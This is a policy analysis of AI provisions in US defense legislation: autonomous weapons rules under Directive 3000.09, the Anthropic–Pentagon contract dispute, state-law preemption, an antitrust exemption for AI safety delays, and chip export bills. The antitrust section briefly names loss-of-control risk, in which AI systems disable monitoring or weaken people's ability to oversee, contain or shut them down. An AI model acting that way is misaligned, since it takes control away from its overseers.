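The subcommittee's other proposal, a **rapid deployment framework**, would set a goal of making new AI systems available on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The chief digital and AI officer would run it, with standard procedures for bringing in vendors, testing security and reusing earlier approvals. The framework would apply only to platforms that serve several parts of the department, so it would bring new models to the chatbot faster but would not affect the specialists' system.

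The 30 days are a goal, and the Pentagon would still have to follow existing law on testing. But the bill lists Sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 act among the rules the framework must work with, and not Section 1533. The bill would also require the officer to measure how long each step takes and report to Congress on progress toward the 30-day goal. It would not require him to report how many models failed a test or what went wrong after deployment, so he would have little reason to delay a model for more tests.

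The goal could also make the assessments under Section 1533 less useful. If the chatbot's platform received a new model every three months, the Pentagon would replace the model at least twice in the seven months it has for the assessments, and might finish assessing a version that nobody used anymore. The team could avoid this by requiring a new check whenever the model changes, since its framework must set time periods for validating models. Some of these checks could be automated to fit more easily into 30 days.

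Basumallik and colleagues list the use of AI agents "at scale and speed" and competition in AI purchasing among the subjects of the House and Senate texts. In the House subcommittee's May document, agents appear only in the proposed committee report, which would not be legally binding. Its two headings on agents cover speeding up their use in joint planning and integrating them into operations. Both concern adoption, so the strongest check on agents on the House side would be the incident program, which applies after something has gone wrong or nearly has.

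Competition affects safety as well as price. If the Pentagon depends on a single developer's model, it will be slow to withdraw that model after a bad assessment, because its staff would have nothing else to use. Section 6602 of the 2026 act already requires the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to provide template contract terms that reduce dependence on any one company's proprietary information and favor products that work with others. An agency that used those terms could replace a failing model more easily, but agency heads only have to consider them.

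## What have defense bills said about human control of weapons?

The main rule on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote for itself in 2012 and updated in 2023, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In three defense acts in a row, Congress demanded more information about how the Pentagon applies the directive but did not change it. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version. Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a defense bill that would write much of the existing version into law.

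### What the directive requires

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, explains the phrase as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It does not require a person to approve each shot. For example, a commander might check that a stretch of sea holds no civilian ships, then send a drone to sink any minelaying boats it finds there over the next six hours. The commander's decision to send the drone could satisfy the directive even though nobody would approve the individual attacks. That decision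 would be much harder to defend if the commander sent the drone into a busy shipping lane without checking.

The standard has never had a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out, so its effect depends largely on who reviews each weapon. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must then approve it before anyone uses it in operations. The directive deals directly with loss of control. Its procedures are meant to ensure that a weapon works as intended, stays within a set area and can be stopped, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

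Any of these officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. A weapon could then reach troops without the usual senior approvals.

The directive mainly covers weapons and does much less about software that recommends targets to people. On the first day of the US operation against Iran in 2026, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, describe speculation that Anthropic's Claude models played a part. They also cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blamed Palantir's targeting program, the Maven Smart System, and the officials behind it. Baker argued that Maven had relied on old information, since the school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until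 2016 at the latest. If he is right, and if people then ordered the strike, the missile was not an autonomous weapon and the directive's reviews would not have caught the error.

### What Congress has demanded to know

The fiscal 2024 defense act requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees on any change to the directive, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The fiscal 2025 act added a yearly report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver.

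Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, so members should be able to discuss at least the main facts in public, although the Pentagon may add a classified annex.

Basumallik and colleagues find a gap in Section 1061. If the Pentagon expected a waiver to last six months and then extended it for three years, it would not have to send a second notice. They also warn that the yearly reports might not list waivers from earlier years. They want Congress to require notice of extensions and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

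These three provisions make the Pentagon more accountable, but they do not make any weapon easier to stop. A notice can arrive 30 days after the waiver, when the weapon may already be in use, and the committees have no power under these sections to reject the waiver. The provisions do give Congress information it would otherwise struggle to get, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop.

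### How the Anthropic dispute reached the bill

According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, the February 2026 contract dispute arose because Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk. At a Senate hearing on May 19, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said all the military services used Anthropic's models and now had about two months to stop.

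At the same hearing, which The Cipher Brief covered, Pentagon Under Secretary Emil Michael objected that Anthropic's terms ruled out uses the Pentagon wanted, including battlefield management, directing interceptions and developing weapons. He also objected that the company had questioned the use of its software in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He argued that the Pentagon's terms were reasonable because Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted a contract covering all lawful uses.

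The Cipher Brief cited news reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had overruled the Pentagon's label for Anthropic's contract with the National Security Agency. The new contract dropped the phrase "any lawful use" and restricted the use of Anthropic's tools on data about American citizens.

The phrase "any lawful use" matters because there was little law on human control of weapons. If a company's terms do not limit how the military uses its AI in weapons, most of the remaining limits come from the general law of war and the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can change. A memorandum Trump issued in June orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The memorandum also bars a company from withdrawing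 a model on its own once the military has deployed it.

The Senate committee's bill covers both subjects of the dispute. It would ban using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, or to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the proposed ban to the dispute. The timing at least partly supports this link. Senator Mark Kelly introduced his bill on human responsibility for weapons on June 4, the day before Trump signed the memorandum, so he was not reacting to the signed order. But the war with Iran had also drawn attention to military AI, and its influence is hard to separate from the dispute's.

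### Did the Pentagon revise the directive?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, gave Hegseth until September 3 to issue an updated directive. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year. The stated reasons are the fast-changing abilities of AI systems and the need for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

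It is unclear whether the Pentagon met this deadline. The defense committees should know, because the 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief them within 30 days of any change. If Hegseth issued the new version on the last possible day, the briefing was due by October 3.

### The House and Senate texts

Both chambers' bills for fiscal 2027 address the directive. The House committee's text would require the Pentagon to revise its policy within a year of enactment and would specify some of what the new version must include. The Senate committee's text would instead write the rules into law. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

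| Subject | House committee's text | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic approach | Pentagon revises its policy within a year | Standards and the existing review process become law |
| Who is responsible | Procedures must identify the people who authorize, supervise and terminate the use of force | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Stopping a weapon | Someone must be responsible for it | The weapon must have a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe for manual control |
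| Planning and target lists | Revised directive must cover them | Human-judgment rules extend to military AI as well as weapons |
| Waivers | Apparently left to the Pentagon | Not directly addressed |

The House text is better at establishing who is to blame. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians, investigators would know which officer had authorized the attack and which one was supposed to be supervising. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer consulted, described a concern that the United States could be legally and ethically exposed if autonomous systems killed civilians without a clear human decision-maker. But an officer can be responsible for stopping a weapon that has no working way to be stopped. This part of the House text is therefore mostly about accountability, although officers who expect to be blamed have good reason to check whether they can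 stop the weapon.

The House text would also extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The extension would at least bring programs such as Maven under the policy, and it is probably the House committee's most useful contribution, because a bad target list can do as much harm as a faulty weapon.

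The Senate text deals more directly with loss of control. Operators would need enough information about what a weapon was doing, and they would have to be able to supervise it, intervene, and take manual control if its autonomy failed. Weapons would have to meet testing criteria, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The text would also require records of how a weapon selected its targets. These mainly serve accountability, since investigators would read them after an attack, but engineers could also use them to fix faults.

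The text would also forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, a Republican, had sought such a ban in 2023. The ban would prevent one catastrophic form of loss of control, in which an AI system decides to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would not stop an AI system from giving a president false warning of an attack. The text leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed on June 2.

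According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's bill largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. This may help explain why the Republican majority accepted the language on human control into the committee's draft, even though that language closely followed a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear whether the waiver in the Pentagon's directive would survive if the Senate text became law. A deputy secretary can waive a Pentagon policy but normally cannot waive a statute unless Congress allows it. On a strict reading, a weapon that gave humans no way to intervene would be illegal however urgent the need. The Pentagon could reply that the bill codifies the existing review process, including the waiver, and that Congress accepted waivers when it wrote Section 1061. Negotiators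 could settle this by adding a sentence to the bill. If they don't, Pentagon lawyers will probably decide first, and they have reason to prefer the reading that keeps the waiver.

### Senator Kelly's amendment

Kelly, who flew combat missions for the Navy, won the committee's approval for an amendment on "ultimate human responsibility". The committee's text includes substantial parts of a bill he had written with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat. The Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines the term as a commander's or operator's ability to do three things:

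- understand the context in which the weapon operates, through training and design;
- supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, "when appropriate given system design";
- ensure that the weapon complies with US and international law.

This is more concrete than "appropriate levels of human judgment", because testers can check whether an operator can stop a weapon. But the design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the rules on supervision, intervention and manual control also depend on the weapon's design. A manufacturer that built a drone without a radio link, perhaps to protect it from jamming, could argue that calling it back was not appropriate for that design. The Arms Control Association's summary of the committee's text lists the same requirements without these qualifications, so the negotiators' exact wording will matter a great deal.

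Kelly's bill would be strictest just before a weapon enters service. The Pentagon could not field it until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office tests weapons in realistic conditions, certified that the weapon allows ultimate human responsibility and works reliably. The review would include an independent team trying to jam, deceive or manipulate the weapon, and testers would have to repeat their tests after any significant software update.

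Certification would apply only to weapons that can select and attack targets "without human supervision". A contractor might avoid it by having one operator watch 200 drones on a screen. The operator would formally be supervising them, but could hardly notice one turning toward the wrong target. The committee's text also gives the test director a central role, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress gives the office this work without the money, testing will be delayed or superficial.

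The bill also requires staff to report cases in which a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent, even if it never fired. This is a good rule because a near miss can reveal loss of control before anyone dies. Kelly modeled the rule on aviation safety reporting. Operators could raise concerns without fear of reprisal, and they would have to take regular tests of their ability to identify and attack targets without AI. The tests matter because a manual override is of little use to an operator who has forgotten how to do the job manually.

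O'Shaughnessy and Oyer wrote that the amendment would effectively override Trump's order to revise the directive. That is true of a revision that removed the review process or the operator's ability to intervene, but the Pentagon could still rewrite anything the statute did not cover. The amendment would not require a person to approve each attack, because the current directive does not require that either.

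Kelly voted against the defense bill containing his amendment, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and Trump's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that a July 14 motion to begin work on the bill in the full Senate won only 50 votes. The negotiators therefore have a committee text that senators outside the committee never had a chance to amend.

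### Should Congress write the directive into law?

Defense Department policies are easier to ignore when nobody outside the department can enforce them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Four of the ten officials who answered its survey said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized positions.

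Supporters of legislation can reasonably cite these findings, but the findings are not direct evidence about Directive 3000.09. The principles come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who led the review, pointed out that a memo is weaker than a department instruction. GAO looked at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. A statute would not fill the seven empty positions. The review supports turning memos into binding rules and paying people to apply them more than it supports turning a directive into a statute.

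A stronger argument for putting the standard in a statute is that Hegseth decides what the directive requires, even though it is supposed to restrain him. His AI strategy favors speed, and he could shorten the reviews or weaken the standard. The 2024 act would require only that he explain this to Congress within 30 days, whereas he would need Congress to agree before a statute could be changed. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, called for robust guardrails in the 2027 bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

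Michael argued for flexibility at the May hearing. Asked whether the directive was keeping pace with the technology, he said, "It absolutely needs updating". He cited lessons from the war with Iran and the need for autonomous systems to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz. The planned Golden Dome missile defense would also include interceptors in space, meant to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. He argued that weapons with different levels of risk need different policies, and that the policy should change more often than it has. Senator Joni Ernst, the Iowa Republican who chaired the hearing, said the budget request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had grown from $225 million to $55 billion.

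Michael is right that the risks differ. A machine that hunts mines endangers far fewer people than one that attacks vehicles in a city, so lighter review seems reasonable. But his examples do not show that the present standard prevents these weapons. Officers could decide in advance where a missile interceptor may operate and what it may attack, and the directive does not require them to approve each launch. Kelly's bill also states that it does not prohibit defensive systems that intercept incoming threats, if they are designed for human supervision.

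Unsettled definitions are a better reason for caution. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the Pentagon should update its definitions. If Congress wrote a poor definition into law, contractors could design weapons that fall just outside it until Congress corrected it. Congress could do that in the next year's defense bill, but the trouble over the 2027 bill shows that even a yearly law can be late or fail.

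Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress codify all or part of the directive, let the Pentagon waive some requirements, and add a sunset of one or two years. The sunset would answer much of Michael's objection, because an outdated rule would soon expire. But supporters would have to persuade Congress to renew the law within a year or two, and if it lapsed, the Pentagon could again rewrite the standard on its own. A longer sunset, perhaps five years, seems safer for the requirements that let people stop a weapon, because they are less likely to go out of date than a definition or a testing method.

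## Which AI provisions were fought over in the final negotiations?

The defense bill can carry measures that advocates of AI rules oppose as well as ones they want. In late 2025 the White House and Republican leaders tried to use it to stop states from regulating AI. In 2026 two senators, with support from several AI safety groups, tried to use it to protect AI companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate on safety.

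### The attempts to block state AI laws

Supporters of preemption first tried another must-pass bill, the Republican tax and spending package of 2025. As a reconciliation bill, it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions had to deal with spending or revenue. Supporters, led by Senator Ted Cruz, therefore tied a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to federal broadband grants. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill would have offered $500 million for AI development, but not to states that heavily regulated AI companies. Democrats argued that the wording would also have let the Commerce Department take back some of the program's existing $42.45 billion, so a state could have lost money for rural internet because of its AI laws.

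The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium. The margin probably overstates the opposition, because senators had little reason to keep supporting a provision that was bound to lose. Still, preemption fared badly when senators had to vote on it separately.

Putting preemption of state AI laws in the defense bill would have avoided a separate vote on it. Mitchell (2025) reported on November 19 in *Moratorium on state AI regulation reemerges* that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was leading the effort to add it during the final negotiations. Trump wrote online, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, a news report on an aggregator site. The White House's AI chief backed the tech companies lobbying for the measure. It was unclear what the text would say, which must have made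 it harder to reassure members who might have accepted a narrow version.

Opponents of preempting state AI laws had to win before the negotiators released the final text. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* describes a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. Senator Josh Hawley also opposed preemption publicly. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), Scalise told reporters on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though Republicans were still looking for another. The text released five days later left it out, and MeriTalk reported strong resistance from both parties.

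It is hard to tell which opponents mattered most. The defense bill usually needs some Democratic votes in the Senate, and adding a measure that 99 senators had rejected in July could have endangered the whole bill. That risk seems a more likely reason the negotiators left it out than the coalition's campaign alone, although the campaign would have made the risk more obvious to them.

### The executive order that followed

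Republican leaders had urged Trump to hold back a draft executive order while they tried to act through the defense bill, according to a news article reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). He signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, four days after the negotiators released their text. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that it also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the broadband program's non-deployment funds, which are not spent on building networks. This penalty resembles the one in the moratorium the Senate had voted down, but it does not affect construction money.

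An executive order cannot cancel a state law, as Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued in an op-ed four days after Trump signed the order. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, and Congress has passed few AI laws that a state law could conflict with. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

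The administration may still be able to weaken state laws without winning in court. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on notices, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. EPIC complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have been only part of the reason for the change, since companies had other objections to the act. But other states could reasonably conclude that a strict AI law now brings a federal lawsuit.

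### What each side wants from a national law

The tech industry's strongest argument for preemption is that companies face conflicting state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members are tech companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. At a panel on December 1, 2026, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. He wanted a single standard for all 50 states. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said, as Keith reported.

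Conflicts like the one over age checks are a burden, especially for small companies that cannot afford to build a different product for each state. But they come from online safety and privacy laws, so a federal law on catastrophic risk would not remove them. A moratorium on all state AI laws would remove many rules that don't conflict with any others. Butler also accepts the idea of a strong federal standard, so he and Schruers differ mainly on whether states could go beyond it.

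CCIA has also been losing in the states. In May 2026, it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

Basumallik and colleagues had expected another attempt to put preemption in the 2027 defense bill, but none seems to have surfaced by early December 2026. Supporters had other options by then, including the FRONTIER Act with its narrower preemption clause. Democrats also had less reason to accept preemption in a year-end deal, since they would control both chambers in January. A late attempt remains possible until the negotiators release their text. The 2025 effort became public less than three weeks before that year's text came out.

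### What the antitrust exemption would allow

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. If three AI developers agreed to delay their next models by three months to run safety tests, a customer could sue them for conspiring to keep a better product off the market. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a note by the law firm Holland & Knight, warned that such agreements raise significant antitrust issues and found that an existing federal law on joint research gives companies only partial protection.

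Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed an exemption in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which they introduced on July 23. It would protect two kinds of cooperation:

- **Sharing:** companies could exchange information about an AI security risk, or help each other with software, hardware, data or staff.
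- **Delay:** companies could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, if they first sent the Justice Department's antitrust chief a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

The risks that qualify under the bill include theft of a model by China or another "covered nation", help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers. Loss of control qualifies if an AI system could substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for it to oversee, contain or shut it down. This definition is much narrower than the one in S. 2938. AI that improves itself qualifies only if the improvement creates a substantial risk of another listed harm.

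The three developers would have to identify a listed risk, such as signs that their models could disable monitoring. They could begin the delay as soon as they sent the notice, because the bill has no waiting period and does not require the department's approval. If a customer sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an "insubstantial part" of the action served purposes other than security. For example, a company whose model was behind schedule and which joined mostly to stop its rivals from getting ahead would lose the protection.

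The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop the agreement by showing that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Dangerous AI development by China is one of those risks, so a department that opposed the delay could argue that the delay would help Chinese companies catch up. The companies' notice would be secret, so the public might never learn that three leading developers had considered their own models too dangerous to release.

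The bill has a serious gap in its wording on agreements to delay or limit AI. It specifies that the sharing exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market or boycotts, but it has no such list for these agreements and doesn't restrict them to the companies' own models. Read literally, it would let several cloud providers agree to deny computing power to a small developer whose model they considered dangerous. They would still have to prove their motives if the developer sued, but a small company might not survive long enough to win. Congress could fix this by limiting the exemption for these agreements to a company's own models and adding a ban on boycotts.

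### Who wanted the exemption, and who objected

Safety advocates have a good reason to want the antitrust exemption. A developer that delays a model on its own may lose customers to rivals that don't, so a company may keep going even if it believes that everyone should slow down. An agreement among developers would remove much of that penalty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called on the industry in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The exemption would also cost the government very little.

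The bill's supporters included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI, as well as Google and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), a press release from Banks's office, is mostly about Chinese espionage and does not mention agreements to delay a model. This emphasis probably helped attract conservative groups that worry more about China than about losing control of AI. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI argued that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats.

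Current and former antitrust officials doubted that companies needed the protection. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, saying that antitrust laws "don't prohibit that kind of work". Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, seemed to agree in part, saying in September that OpenAI needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

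The officials' objection is convincing for information about threats. In 2014 the antitrust agencies issued a policy statement saying that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, and they could do the same for AI. The objection is much less convincing for agreed delays. Mondaq noted that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. An official's reassurance also does not stop a customer from suing. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported the bill as a way to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. Schnabel's organization, the Law Reform Institute, had endorsed the bill.

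Another objection is that an antitrust exemption would help the largest companies protect themselves from competitors. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Some lawmakers and smaller tech companies had the same worry. AI companies may also have wanted more than Banks and Schiff offered. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that they had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

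The exemption in the Banks–Schiff bill is narrower than that, but the gap on boycotts gives Ferguson's objection some force. The exemption also does not require anyone to cooperate. A developer that refused to join a delay could keep releasing models and win the customers the others gave up, so agreements would be most useful if all the leading companies joined.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new AI abilities was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. One answer it offered was that existing antitrust principles were sufficient.

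### What happened to the exemption

The stand-alone bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to WTFVote's *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*. Its House companion, H.R. 9914, went to the House Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design*. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed adding a similar antitrust exemption to the defense bill in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33 Offered by Mr. Latta of Ohio*. His text protects exchanges of information for "coordinating strategies" to delay AI, while the Senate bill also protects agreements to delay it. A court might treat an agreement differently from the discussions that led to it, so the choice of version could affect whether companies were willing to commit to a delay.

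*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow AI antitrust exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report based on one unnamed person, also described the exemption as part of an annual defense bill. It is unclear whether it survived the negotiations that followed.

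### Why the chip bills did better

Measures on chip exports to China had a clearer path in 2026 than in 2025. In October 2025 the Senate passed its defense bill with Banks's GAIN AI Act among the noncontroversial amendments, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting advanced AI chips. Negotiators dropped it after Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, lobbied against it with White House support. In early December 2026, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put three chip bills in the 2027 text, as Eastland reported for Bloomberg. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China, the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales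 of chipmaking equipment. Part of the difference was a scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over affairs, one of them with a suspected Chinese spy, and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. But Senate leaders were already planning in July to include the three bills, according to an article on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three by then. Trump had also repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, so Nvidia could not count on the White House as it had in 2025.

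The president supported preemption in 2025, but it had a bad record in the Senate. GAIN AI had passed the Senate, but the White House opposed it. The 2026 chip bills had support in both parties and House committee approval, and Trump at least partly agreed with them. The antitrust exemption has sponsors in both parties, but antitrust enforcers doubt it is needed. Neither Judiciary Committee seems to have voted on it.

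### Where the 2027 bill stands

Negotiators had not released a final text by early December 2026, so the AI provisions have no final section numbers. Bloomberg expected the text within days. The table shows the status of the main AI subjects.

| Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip exports to China | Congressional leaders and committee chairs had cleared three bills for the final text |
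| Antitrust exemption | September reports placed it in the defense legislation; its later status is unclear |
| Preemption of state AI laws | No known attempt to add it |
| Human control of weapons | In both the House and Senate committee texts, with different wording |
| Reports of AI incidents | In the House committee's text |

Roger Wicker and Jack Reed in the Senate and Mike Rogers and Adam Smith in the House were the four Armed Services leaders handling the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to all four in October, in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), when the two committees' texts were months old. Wicker and Rogers would lose their chairs in January, so they had a strong reason to finish the bill before then.

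Money was the main obstacle. The administration had asked for $1.1 trillion in regular defense spending and another $350 billion through a party-line reconciliation bill, according to The Legal 500. If the reconciliation bill failed, Congress would have to fit programs such as missile defense and drones into the regular budget. Defense Daily's *Kaine* quoted Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, predicting that the policy bill and the spending bill would "get resolved at the same time". The dispute over total defense spending could therefore delay even an AI provision that nobody opposed.

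The best argument for a "clean" bill, one without measures from outside defense policy, is that every addition gives some members another reason to vote against the bill, and if it fails, the testing and weapons rules fail with it. Additions made in the final negotiations can also escape proper scrutiny. Lobbyists see the bill as an opportunity. In Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025), Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, called it "the last train leaving the station in 2025".

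A strict rule against additions would have kept preemption out, but it would also have excluded the chip bills and the antitrust exemption. A more reasonable test would be whether the committee responsible for a subject had already examined the measure. The chip bills do fairly well because the House Foreign Affairs Committee had worked on them for months. The 2025 preemption proposal, which had no public text, fails the test. The antitrust exemption has a published text but seems to have had no committee vote, and a Judiciary Committee markup might have caught its gap on boycotts.

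## Have laws lasted better than executive orders?

Advocates who tried to put AI provisions in the defense bill assumed that a statute would outlast an executive order. The clearest evidence for this is President Biden's AI order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. But some rules that presidents and agencies made without Congress have lasted much longer, and an agency can ignore a law that is still in force.

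It therefore helps to ask whether each rule stays in force, whether officials carry it out, whether anyone can make them, and how much it covers. A law requiring a yearly report on the Pentagon's AI might stay in force for a decade, but it would achieve little if the Pentagon stopped sending the report and nobody could penalize it, or if the report covered only office software.

### Biden's order

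Most of Biden's AI order, signed on October 30, 2023, instructed federal agencies, but one part applied to companies. A developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department, describe how it protected the model's weights, and share the results of its safety tests. Biden could require this without new legislation because the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets presidents collect information from industries that matter to national defense.

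The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Trump did so on January 20, 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. The repeal ended the requirement that companies report large training runs. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed a president to demand those reports but did not oblige him to, so the requirement lapsed when the order was repealed.

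A finished regulation might have lasted better than an executive order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Biden left office. Repealing a finished rule would normally have taken the new administration months of formal procedure, though it could have declined to enforce the rule in the meantime.

The order covered more than anything Congress has passed since. It required the largest developers to report safety results to the government, whoever their customers were. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act would require this again in different ways. The companies' reports were confidential, so it is hard to tell how much the government learned from them.

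Biden also issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, which stayed in force for more than 16 months of Trump's second term. A new president can cancel a predecessor's instructions in a day, but usually cancels only the ones he dislikes or has promised to cancel.

### A testing center without a statute

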